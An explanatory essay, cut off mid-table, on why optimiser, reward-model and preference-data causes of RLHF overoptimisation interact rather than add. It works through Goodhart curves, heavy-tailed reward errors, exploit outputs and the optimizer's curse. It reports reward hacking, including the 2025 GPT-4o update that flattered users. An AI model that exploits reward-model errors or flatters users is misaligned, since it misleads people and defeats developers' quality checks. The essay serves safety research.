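# Why optimiser, reward-model and data causes of proxy failure interact rather than add

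## The three causes, and what it would mean for them to add up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used family of methods for getting a language model to give the answers people prefer. Because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, developers collect human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The scores are a proxy for what people want, and optimising hard for them can make the answers worse than they were at the start. They may become longer, more flattering or more confidently wrong while the scores keep rising. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

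Such a failure has three obvious possible causes: the optimiser that pushed up the scores, the reward model that gave them, and the data used to train the reward model. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF, lists errors that correspond roughly to these three. The reward model may be unable to fit people's preferences, it may overfit its data, and the training of the language model may itself go wrong. Lambert calls it an open research question which of these errors produce the failures. Whether it is meaningful to assign each cause a percentage of the failure depends on how the causes combine.

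### From preferences to a policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on high-quality examples. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers use these preference data to train the reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

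Reward-model training is usually based on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is an answer's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give even odds, and a one-point lead for A means that about 73% of judgements favour it. Training fits the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

In the last phase an optimiser goes to work on the language model, which now goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. With reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

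average reward-model score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy and β sets its weight. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a hard limit instead: the policy may move as far as a budget K and no further.

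Best-of-N is a simpler optimiser that leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It samples N outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The result still counts as a new policy because this selection changes how often each output is returned.

The proxy reward is the score that the optimiser maximises. The gold reward is the true quality of an output, which nobody observes directly, so experimenters use a large fixed model in place of human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its labels. Aouad and colleagues did much the same with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Gold reward in such experiments is exact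 and easy to obtain, but Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can themselves miss what people intend, for instance when labellers choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. An experiment with a gold model cannot measure that part of the failure.

### How hard the optimiser searches

Search strength is how hard the optimiser selects for proxy reward. For best-of-N, it can be reported as N. The more general measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence in the penalty above, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the policy is unchanged, and log 2, or about 0.69 nats, if the new policy discards half of the old probability and doubles the rest.

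For best-of-N, researchers conventionally use the formula

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. It follows from ranks. Give every possible output a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy reward, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of N draws falls below a level u only if all N draws do, which happens with probability u^N, so its density is N·u^(N−1). That density is also the ratio of new to old probability. Its average logarithm under the new policy is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/N.

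The argument assumes that no two draws tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, the policy always picks the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close when every output is so improbable that N² times the probability of the most likely one is far below 1. Long free-form answers will often meet that condition at moderate N, but one-word answers will not.

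KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing how much different optimisers have optimised. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more of it than best-of-N for comparable changes in reward, and they advise against using it for such comparisons. It is therefore unclear what "twice as much search" means when comparing two optimisers, though the phrase is clear when applied to one.

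### Additivity and the interaction contrast

Let L(o, r, d) be the size of the failure when developers use optimiser settings o, reward model r and preference data d. To fix ideas, let L be the amount by which the policy's average gold reward falls short of some fixed standard. The three causes are additive if there are functions f, g and h such that

L(o, r, d) = f(o) + g(r) + h(d)

for every combination of settings. Each function depends on one cause and ignores the other two.

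This is a strong condition. Suppose developers change the optimiser settings from o to o′ and leave everything else alone. The terms g(r) and h(d) cancel, and the failure changes by f(o′) − f(o). That expression doesn't contain r or d, so the change must do the same harm with an excellent reward model as with a terrible one, and with a thousand comparisons as with a million. Conversely, if the effect of changing each cause never depends on the other two, L has the additive form. Blame would then be easy to assign, because the extra failure relative to a baseline (reference settings for all three causes) would split exactly into three amounts, one due to each cause.

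Testing for additivity means changing two causes separately and then together. The made-up example below holds the data fixed and measures failure in arbitrary units.

| | Accurate reward model | Poor reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Weak search | 2 | 4 |
| Strong search | 3 | 12 |

The baseline is weak search with the accurate reward model. Strong search alone adds 1 point of failure and the poor reward model alone adds 2. Both together add 10, not the 3 they would add if the causes were additive. The interaction contrast is the effect of changing both factors minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone, here 10 − (1 + 2) = 7. It also equals the failure that strong search adds with the poor reward model (8) minus what it adds with the accurate one (1). These 7 points arise only when both changes are present, and nothing in the table supports attributing them to the search rather than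 to the reward model.

With three causes, additivity requires a zero contrast for every pair of causes, at every setting of the third. A single nonzero contrast refutes it, whereas a single zero shows little. (The contrast also depends on the scale on which one measures failure, and a change of scale removes some interactions and not others.)

Published results contain such contrasts, even where researchers were not looking for them. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of five preference datasets, using both PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. Switching from DPO to PPO raised the score on safety benchmarks by 12.1 points with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare chatbots, but lowered it by 0.1 with a synthetic dataset called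 UltraFeedback, a contrast of 12.2 points. On the other three datasets the effect lay between −0.7 and +0.6. The average gain of 2.3 points describes none of the five. These results call for some caution, because the paper gives one score per combination with no indication of the spread between repeated runs, and the Chatbot Arena set was a third of the size of the others. But the noise would have to be very large to explain a 12.2-point contrast.

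Writers on the subject also use "interaction" more loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes these failures to the interaction of three forces: the compression of rich human values into a simple score, the pressure of optimisation, and the mutual adaptation of policy and evaluator. This hypothesis about mechanism may well be right, but it does not by itself establish the size or even the sign of any contrast.

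### Causes that do not stay separate

There are two problems with our treatment of L so far, which assumes that developers can set its three arguments (the optimiser, the reward model and the data) independently.

Preference data acts mainly through the reward model. In the standard pipeline, the policy is trained on the reward model's scores and not directly on the preference pairs. If r means the finished reward model, the data makes no further difference once r is fixed, so it can't count as a separate cause. To keep data as a cause, r has to mean the recipe for a reward model (its size, architecture and training procedure). The causes then form a chain in which data and recipe together produce the reward model, and its scores feed into the optimiser.

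Effects need not be additive even in the early part of this chain, before any policy is trained. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, both on UltraFeedback alone and on a larger mixture of datasets, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The mixture raised the smaller model's score from 61.0 to 79.8 and the larger model's from 73.6 to 73.9. The effect of the better data therefore depended on the size of the reward model, with a gain of 18.8 points for the smaller and 0.3 for the larger.

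The other problem is that some methods have no separate reward model. DPO uses the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, in which the best policy's probability for each output is the starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this to express the reward as β times the logarithm of new over old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Developers can then minimise the resulting loss by adjusting the policy directly on the preference pairs. One network serves as both policy and implicit reward model, so developers cannot replace one and keep the other.

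Removing the separate reward model does not remove the failure. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and two related methods also deteriorate when the policy moves too far. Switching from PPO to DPO does complicate comparisons, because it changes the optimiser and also removes the separate reward model, one of the other causes. The 12.2-point contrast above is therefore not purely a contrast between optimiser and data.

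*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF theoretically, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The result depends on whether the class of reward models contains the true reward and whether the class of policies contains the best policy. If both do, the two methods perform equally well. If only the policy class falls short, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and strictly better in some environments. If only the reward class falls short, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both fall short, neither method is better in general.

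Shi and colleagues construct an environment where the choice of method and the richness of the policy class do not contribute additively. If they did, the gap between the methods would be the same for a rich policy class as for a poor one, but it is zero for the rich class and nonzero for the poor one. Finite-sample noise cannot explain this difference.

### What "how much was due to X?" can mean

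Even if we had every value of L we wanted, the question "How much was due to the reward model?" would still be ambiguous, because people use it to ask at least three different things.

Sometimes they want to know why, across many runs, some failed worse than others. The answer depends on which settings the runs used. Imagine a laboratory whose runs all use strong search, half with the accurate reward model from the made-up table and half with the poor one. Failure is 3 with the accurate model and 12 with the poor one, so the reward model explains all of the variation. Search explains none, because it never varied. Yet weaker search would have cut the bad failures from 12 to 4.

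Rankings of causes by the gains they offer similarly depend on the options compared. Ivison and colleagues compared fourteen datasets and two algorithms, and concluded that better preference data brings the largest improvements, ahead of the choice of algorithm. With DPO, overall averages ran from 51.5 for the worst dataset to 61.0 for the best, but the three best lay within 1.8 points of each other. The ranking is sound advice for someone choosing among those datasets and algorithms, but it need not hold for others.

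At other times the question is about the cause of one particular failure. Attributing that failure to the reward model then requires a baseline, which is another reward model to compare it with. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the flattery in combination, partly by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept it in check.

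This looks like an interaction, but the effects may simply have added up. OpenAI also reports that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy at the time, so each change could have added a little flattery that nobody measured, and the sum could have been enough for users to notice. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a larger version of the two-by-two table, with sycophancy scores for the old model, each change alone and the combination.

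Finally, people may want to know what to change next, and for that the starting point is the current system rather than the baseline. In the made-up table, a developer facing a failure of 12 could reduce it by 8 points by weakening the search or by 9 by replacing the reward model. These numbers can't be shares of blame, since they sum to 17 and the failure exceeds its baseline by only 10. They are still a good guide to the next change, provided the developer makes one change and then measures again, because weakening the search reduces the failure by only 1 point once the accurate reward model is in place.

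## How search picks out the reward model's errors

In the made-up table, strong search did little harm with the accurate reward model and a great deal with the poor one. This pattern is to be expected, because an output can get a high proxy reward either by being good or by being overrated by the reward model. An optimiser that selects on the score alone favours both kinds, so overrated outputs are more common among its results than among the starting policy's outputs. Even if the reward model's errors average zero over ordinary outputs, they will usually be positive over the selected ones. How much this matters depends on the kind of error, as two small examples show.

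### Random noise

Suppose that gold reward is normally distributed over the starting policy's outputs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that proxy reward is gold reward plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The optimiser is best-of-N. Let a_N be the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws, which is 0 for N = 1, about 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000.

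With a perfect reward model (s = 0), the chosen output has an average gold reward of a_N. With noise, the proxy scores have variance 1 + s², so the winning score averages a_N·√(1 + s²). Only part of that score is real. Gold reward contributes 1 part in 1 + s² of the variance, and for normal variables the same fraction of any given score is gold on average, so an output with score u has an expected gold reward of u/(1 + s²). Multiplying the two gives

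average gold reward = a_N / √(1 + s²).

The loss against a perfect proxy is therefore

loss = a_N × (1 − 1/√(1 + s²)).

For N = 100 and s = 1, the winning score averages 3.55, half of it gold reward and half error. The developers get an average gold reward of 1.77, about 0.73 less than the 2.51 they would get with a perfect reward model.

The first factor of this loss depends only on the search and the second only on the reward model, so the loss is zero if either factor is zero. A noisy reward model does no harm when N = 1, because its scores aren't used to choose anything. With a perfect reward model, the loss is zero by definition. Starting from N = 1 and s = 0, raising either N or s alone adds no loss, while raising both adds 0.73, so the interaction contrast is the whole loss. The contrast is the same if failure is measured against a fixed standard. Search alone reduces that failure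 by 2.51, noise alone leaves it unchanged, and both together reduce it by 1.77, which is 0.73 less than the sum of the separate reductions.

A less extreme baseline gives a smaller contrast, but the causes are still not additive. At N = 10 and s = 0.5, the loss is 0.16. Raising N to 100 adds 0.10, raising s to 1 adds 0.29, and doing both adds 0.57.

In this example, gold reward still rises with N at every level of noise, but it rises less than it would with a better reward model.

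### A rare exploit

Now suppose that the reward model is exactly right about nearly every output, but that a small fraction q of outputs are bad, with a gold reward of −h, and get the top proxy score. They might contain some phrase that the reward model happens to overrate enormously. With probability (1 − q)^N, none of the N draws is an exploit and the optimiser returns the best of them, worth a_N on average. Otherwise it returns an exploit. So

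average gold reward = (1 − q)^N · a_N − h·(1 − (1 − q)^N).

The table compares this reward model, with q = 0.001 and h = 5, with a perfect one and with the noisy one.

| N | Perfect proxy | Noise, s = 1 | Exploit, q = 0.001, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −1.97 |

At N = 10, exploits barely reduce gold reward, because the optimiser finds one in only about 1% of searches. Gold reward peaks at about 1.90 near N = 50, then drops below that of a single random draw before N reaches 500. At N = 1,000, the optimiser finds an exploit in 63% of searches.

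The two faulty reward models appear equally good when tested with N = 100 candidates. At N = 1,000, one yields a gain of 0.52 and the other a loss of 3.76. Whether more search causes failure therefore depends on which of the reward model's errors the search finds.

### The curves of 2022

Real reward models can produce the rise and fall of the exploit example. The best-known measurements come from the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, who used models of the GPT-3 series. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked gold reward as a function of d = √KL, setting it to zero at the start. Their fitted curves were

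best-of-N: gold reward = d·(A − B·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d·(A − B·log d),

where A and B are positive coefficients that differ between the two methods and may vary with the reward model. A says how quickly optimisation pays at first, and B how quickly the gains go into reverse.

The square root makes sense given the noise example. Shifting the mean of a standard normal distribution by m requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2 nats, so the best possible gain is proportional to √KL, and we would expect a straight line in d if noise were the only problem. The best-of-N curve is instead a parabola that peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(A/B − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

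Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept these because they fitted best. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The curves for different reward models all start at zero and then spread apart, so search and the reward model do not contribute additively. If they did, the curves would stay a constant distance apart and, since they start at the same point, would coincide. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, larger reward models had smaller values of B under both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single A fitted every size, so the gap between two reward models is d·log d multiplied by the difference between their B values. This gap grows steadily once d exceeds 1.

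Gao and colleagues also derived the formula in the noise example. With independent normal noise, gold reward can only rise with proxy reward, so they concluded that something else must explain the fall. They attributed it mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. This is a plausible interpretation of B, but they did not test it separately.

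The same experiments help explain why reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-N. The divergence of best-of-N grows roughly with log N, because it only reweights what the starting policy already writes. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each step starts from the previous policy, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence is unrelated to reward, since a policy's phrasing can change without affecting either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and later reached a higher peak gold reward.

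A KL penalty did not raise the gold reward that PPO reached at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, though this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Heavy and light tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that how well a KL penalty can protect gold reward depends largely on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. They write proxy reward as gold reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct), as with a power law. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

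Their first theorem applies when proxy reward has a heavy-tailed distribution. For any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some new distribution reaches the target within the limit. The construction moves a small probability, about c/t, onto outputs scoring above t, which raises the average by at least about c. The resulting KL divergence is at most about c/t times log(1/p), where p is the original probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so a large enough t makes the divergence arbitrarily small.

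Suppose that, under the original policy, the probability of a score above t is t^(−3) for t ≥ 1. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion draws. A policy that produces them once in a thousand draws has an average score about 15 points higher, but its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.02 nats. If the original scores were standard normal, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

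If the extreme scores come from error and gold reward is light-tailed, such a policy has very high proxy reward but almost the same gold reward as the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that these policies exist, and another extends the result to language models, but neither shows that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both proxy reward and KL will grow as the penalty weakens.

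They also prove that if gold reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero. The noise example is one such case. The tails matter in a similar way if one replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Given independence and some technical conditions on the tails, as the threshold rises, average gold reward returns to its starting value if the error has a much heavier tail than gold reward, and grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough.

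Kwa and colleagues tested which kind of tail reward models have, using two open models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia-based model's scores looked approximately normal on random strings of tokens, as did Starling's on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The team also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would incur about 13 nats of KL divergence, while gaining less than 0.03 points of reward.

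This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but the measurements are of total reward, not the error, and 16,000 samples provide little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000. A histogram of scores also does not show whether the highest-scoring outputs are any good. An exploit only has to score slightly higher than the other candidates to be selected, so the histogram can look normal even when exploits win.

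In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small reward model and used a stronger one as the gold standard. They varied how heavy the reward tails were by replacing each proxy score r with |r|^κ, keeping the original sign, where κ was 1, 6, 8 or 10. Larger powers stretch the extremes more. Under a KL penalty with κ above 1, proxy reward generally kept rising while gold reward rose and then collapsed.

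Zhang and colleagues' transformation leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so best-of-N would choose the same outputs for every κ and get the same gold reward. A reinforcement-learning optimiser is affected because it responds to the size of the scores as well as their order. The transformation is therefore a fault only in combination with certain optimisers, which makes it hard to attribute to the reward model alone.

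Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large increases in an output's probability more severely. In the power-law example above, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a Rényi divergence of order 2 of almost 14 nats. They prove that capping the Rényi divergence limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though this does not guarantee that gold reward improves. In their experiments, higher orders brought proxy and gold reward closer together. They also note that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so their experiments are stress tests and do not show that such collapses are typical.

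### Errors that go with low quality

If open reward models have light tails, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely one is that error and gold reward are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make an answer worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. Error and gold reward are also dependent in the exploit example, where the overrated outputs are all bad. Finding those outputs takes gold reward far below its starting level, whereas independent heavy-tailed error only returns it to that level.

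El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and finds that the relationship between them also matters. In one case it considers, large discrepancies occur with low values of the goal. Optimisation then drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, which is the opposite of what tails alone would suggest.

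Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes the role of the KL penalty explicit. His reward is a weighted average, w·v + (1 − w)·z, of an output's true quality v and a spurious feature z that the preference data happened to reward. The factor e^(r/β) in the optimal KL-penalised policy, familiar from DPO, then becomes

exp((w·v + (1 − w)·z)/β),

before rescaling. As the penalty weight β falls, both parts of the exponent grow, and the spurious part can come to dominate the selection.

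In a simple example, a prompt has two possible answers. The usual answer has quality 0.9 and none of the spurious feature (z = 0). The bad answer has quality 0.2 and the full spurious feature (z = 1), and the starting policy gives it 1% of the time. With w = 0.5, the usual answer's reward is 0.45 and the bad answer's is 0.60. After optimisation, the bad answer's share is 1.2% at β = 1, 4.3% at β = 0.1 and 95% at β = 0.02, and average quality falls from 0.89 to 0.24 over that range. With w = 1, the same reduction in β would nearly eliminate the bad answer, so whether weakening the penalty helps or does great harm depends on the reward model.

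Gans's formula also shows when a spurious feature is harmless. If z is independent of v under the starting policy, its effect averages to the same factor at every level of quality, and that factor cancels in the rescaling. Quality still improves as β falls, though more slowly than with an accurate reward, much as in the noise example. A spurious feature does damage when it is more common, or more extreme, among bad outputs.

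### The optimizer's curse, and a proxy that avoids it

Choosing the highest-scoring option tends to favour overrated ones even when the scores are unbiased, so these failures need not all come from using the wrong kind of score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) makes this argument for decision analysis. An executive who chooses the project with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased, because the analysts are likely to have overrated the winner.

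*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen project is worth no more than the truly best one, and its estimate is at least as high. The estimate minus the true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen project as for the best one. For the best project, this difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so for the chosen project it averages zero or more.

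With three projects of equal value and independent standard normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 (a_3). Real differences between the projects reduce it. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54 for three projects whose values are one unit apart, replacing the original article's figure of 0.22. Positive correlation between the errors also reduces the disappointment. An error shared by every candidate does not change their ranking, so best-of-N selects the same answer even if the reward model overrates all answers to a prompt equally.

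Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst combines a prior distribution for the true values with the estimates, then ranks the projects by their posterior means, which are their expected true values given the evidence. If the prior and the error model are correct, choosing the project with the highest posterior mean causes no expected disappointment.

The same reasoning applies to reward models. Suppose that, for each prompt, outputs with proxy score u have an average gold reward of u. Best-of-N chooses by score alone, so the average gold reward of its choices equals the average winning score, which cannot fall as N rises. Best-of-N therefore cannot overoptimise under this condition. The objection is correct, and search does not inevitably turn a reward model's uncertainty into harm.

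Scoring outputs by their posterior mean does not make the causes additive, however. In the noise example, the posterior mean is the original score divided by 1 + s². Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so the optimiser returns the same output with the same gold reward. The score now correctly predicts that reward as 1.77 instead of 3.55, but the reward is still 0.73 lower than with a perfect proxy. The correction helps much more in the exploit example. The posterior mean of a top-scoring output there is −5, so the exploits drop to the bottom of the ranking and best-of-1,000 yields a gold reward of about 3.24 instead of −1.97.

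Trained reward models are not guaranteed to meet this condition. Bradley–Terry training does not require a correct prior over answer quality. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions in the Bayesian remedy are supposed to come from, and the same question applies here. If the prior is wrong, using the posterior mean removes the disappointment only from the analyst's own forecasts, and the actual results can still fall short of them.

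Nor is it enough for the errors to be unbiased in the ordinary sense. Smith and Winkler, in a passage quoted in the discussion below the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, point out that their estimates are unbiased given the true values, whereas the person choosing knows only the estimates. Kwa and colleagues have an example where this matters. Gold reward is standard normal, and the error is zero except for outputs with gold reward between −1 and 1, where it is normal with mean zero and a large variance. The proxy is unbiased at every level of gold reward. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle band, so selecting for them never pushes average gold reward much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because outputs near the top of the band need the least help from the error.)

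When some scores are noisier than others, correcting for the noise can also change which output should win. A commenter on the same blog post imagines ten boxes of coins with an estimate written on each. One estimate is exactly right, at 50. The other nine are very noisy, and the highest is 60, though each of those boxes contains 45 coins. Someone who allows for the noise takes the box marked 50. If a reward model outputs only a single number, the optimiser cannot distinguish the exact estimate from the noisy ones.

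Checking calibration on ordinary outputs is not enough either. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies after the experiments so that the scores matched the gold model's confidence as well as possible on validation data. As they note, this has no effect on best-of-N, and gold reward still peaked and then fell. The condition has to hold among the highest-scoring outputs for each prompt, and under reinforcement learning it has to keep holding as the policy changes what it writes. Those outputs may rarely appear in the data. With q = 0.001, a set of 500 comparisons contains one exploit on average, while an optimiser that draws 1,000 candidates per prompt finds an average of one for every prompt.

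## How the amount of preference data limits what search can gain

A strong search finds outputs that are rare in preference data, so its gains should depend on how much data the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the preference dataset, but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one, arguing that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min{K, log M}, where K is the KL budget in nats and M is the number of comparisons.

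### A ceiling on the gain

Their model has a large set of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. If p is small, a comparison made for one prompt rarely helps with another, so p represents how well preference data generalise. Each of the M comparisons shows which of two responses has the higher gold reward, and whoever chooses the pairs doesn't know the rewards or the later prompt. The starting policy picks among admissible responses regardless of reward, so its average reward is μ. The optimised policy can use the comparisons in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K.

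Under these assumptions, the average gold reward can exceed μ by at most

σ · √(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound depends only on the smaller of the two quantities. It doesn't include the reward model because it holds for every way of turning comparisons into a policy.

The proof derives one ceiling from K and another from M. For K, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the chosen response's lead over μ, for some positive number t. Under the starting policy the chosen reward is an ordinary normal draw, so the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). This gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

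gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The inequality holds for every t, and t = √(2K)/σ makes the right-hand side smallest, at σ√(2K).

For M, the proof counts responses. The M comparisons mention at most 2M of them. They contain no information about any other response, so choosing an unmentioned one earns μ on average. All of the gain must come from responses that are both mentioned and admissible, of which there are on average at most 2pM. Even a policy that knew their exact gold rewards could do no better than take the best one. Let Z be that response's lead over μ, or zero if none has a lead. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × lead) over all these responses, and its average is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

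average Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

which is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. The same choice of t finishes the proof. The logarithm reflects how slowly the maximum of normal draws grows with their number.

To show that the ceiling is roughly attainable, Aouad and colleagues pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and gives the full ranking. The policy then draws about e^K admissible responses from this set and returns the highest-ranked, much like best-of-N. When K and p√(2M) are both large, the gain approaches σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}). For very large M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The result also holds for noisy labels when ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win, although small datasets then give smaller gains.

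The proxy in this construction is a posterior mean, so gold reward levels off instead of falling when search goes beyond what the data support.

The arrangement of the comparisons matters as well as their number. If every response appears in only one comparison, the best available choice is a response that won its comparison. Such a response has an average lead of σ/√π, or 0.56σ, however large M and K are.

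### When only the scarcer factor counts

The table gives the ceiling for σ = 1 and p = 0.01. A budget of 2 nats corresponds to best-of-19, and a budget of 8 nats to about best-of-8,100.

| | K = 2 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| M = 300 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| M = 300,000 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Relative to the top-left cell, more search alone adds nothing, more data alone adds 0.03, and both together add 2.03. The interaction contrast is therefore 2.00.

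These are ceilings, and the developers may get much less. With 300,000 comparisons, the all-pairs construction ranks 774 responses, of which fewer than eight are admissible on average. It gains only about 1.4 at K = 8. With 300 comparisons, the ranked set usually contains no admissible response. But suppose a team could reach every ceiling in the table.

A team with 300 comparisons and 2 nats of search that wanted a gain of 4.00 falls short by 2.03. Supplying only the missing search recovers none of this, and supplying only the missing data recovers 0.03. If the team instead starts with plenty of both, cutting the data to 300 comparisons reduces the gain by 2.03 and cutting the search to 2 nats reduces it by 2.00, so the separate losses add up to about twice the joint loss. Each shortage therefore seems to explain almost none of the loss when measured by the effect of fixing it alone, but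 nearly all of it when measured by the effect of introducing it alone.

The team can still ask which factor limits the gain now, and how much the gain could rise before the other factor takes over. With M = 300 comparisons, data is the limit at both K = 8 and K = 2, but more data could add 2.03 to the gain at K = 8, about doubling it, and only 0.03 at K = 2. At K = 2, search becomes the limit at about 320 comparisons. Making full use of 8 nats would take about 149,000 comparisons, since each extra nat requires roughly 2.7 times as much data.

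### The experiments

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M using their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter language model, and split them into 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. On 128 new prompts, they ran best-of-N with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any N.

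They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses by e^(r/β), as in the optimal KL-penalised policy. In some runs they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. For each setting, they fitted peak gold reward as a linear function of √log M, and then of each of three alternative expressions. The table shows the share of variation each fit explained (R²) in four of the ten settings.

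| Proxy, labels, optimiser | √log M | log M | √M | M |
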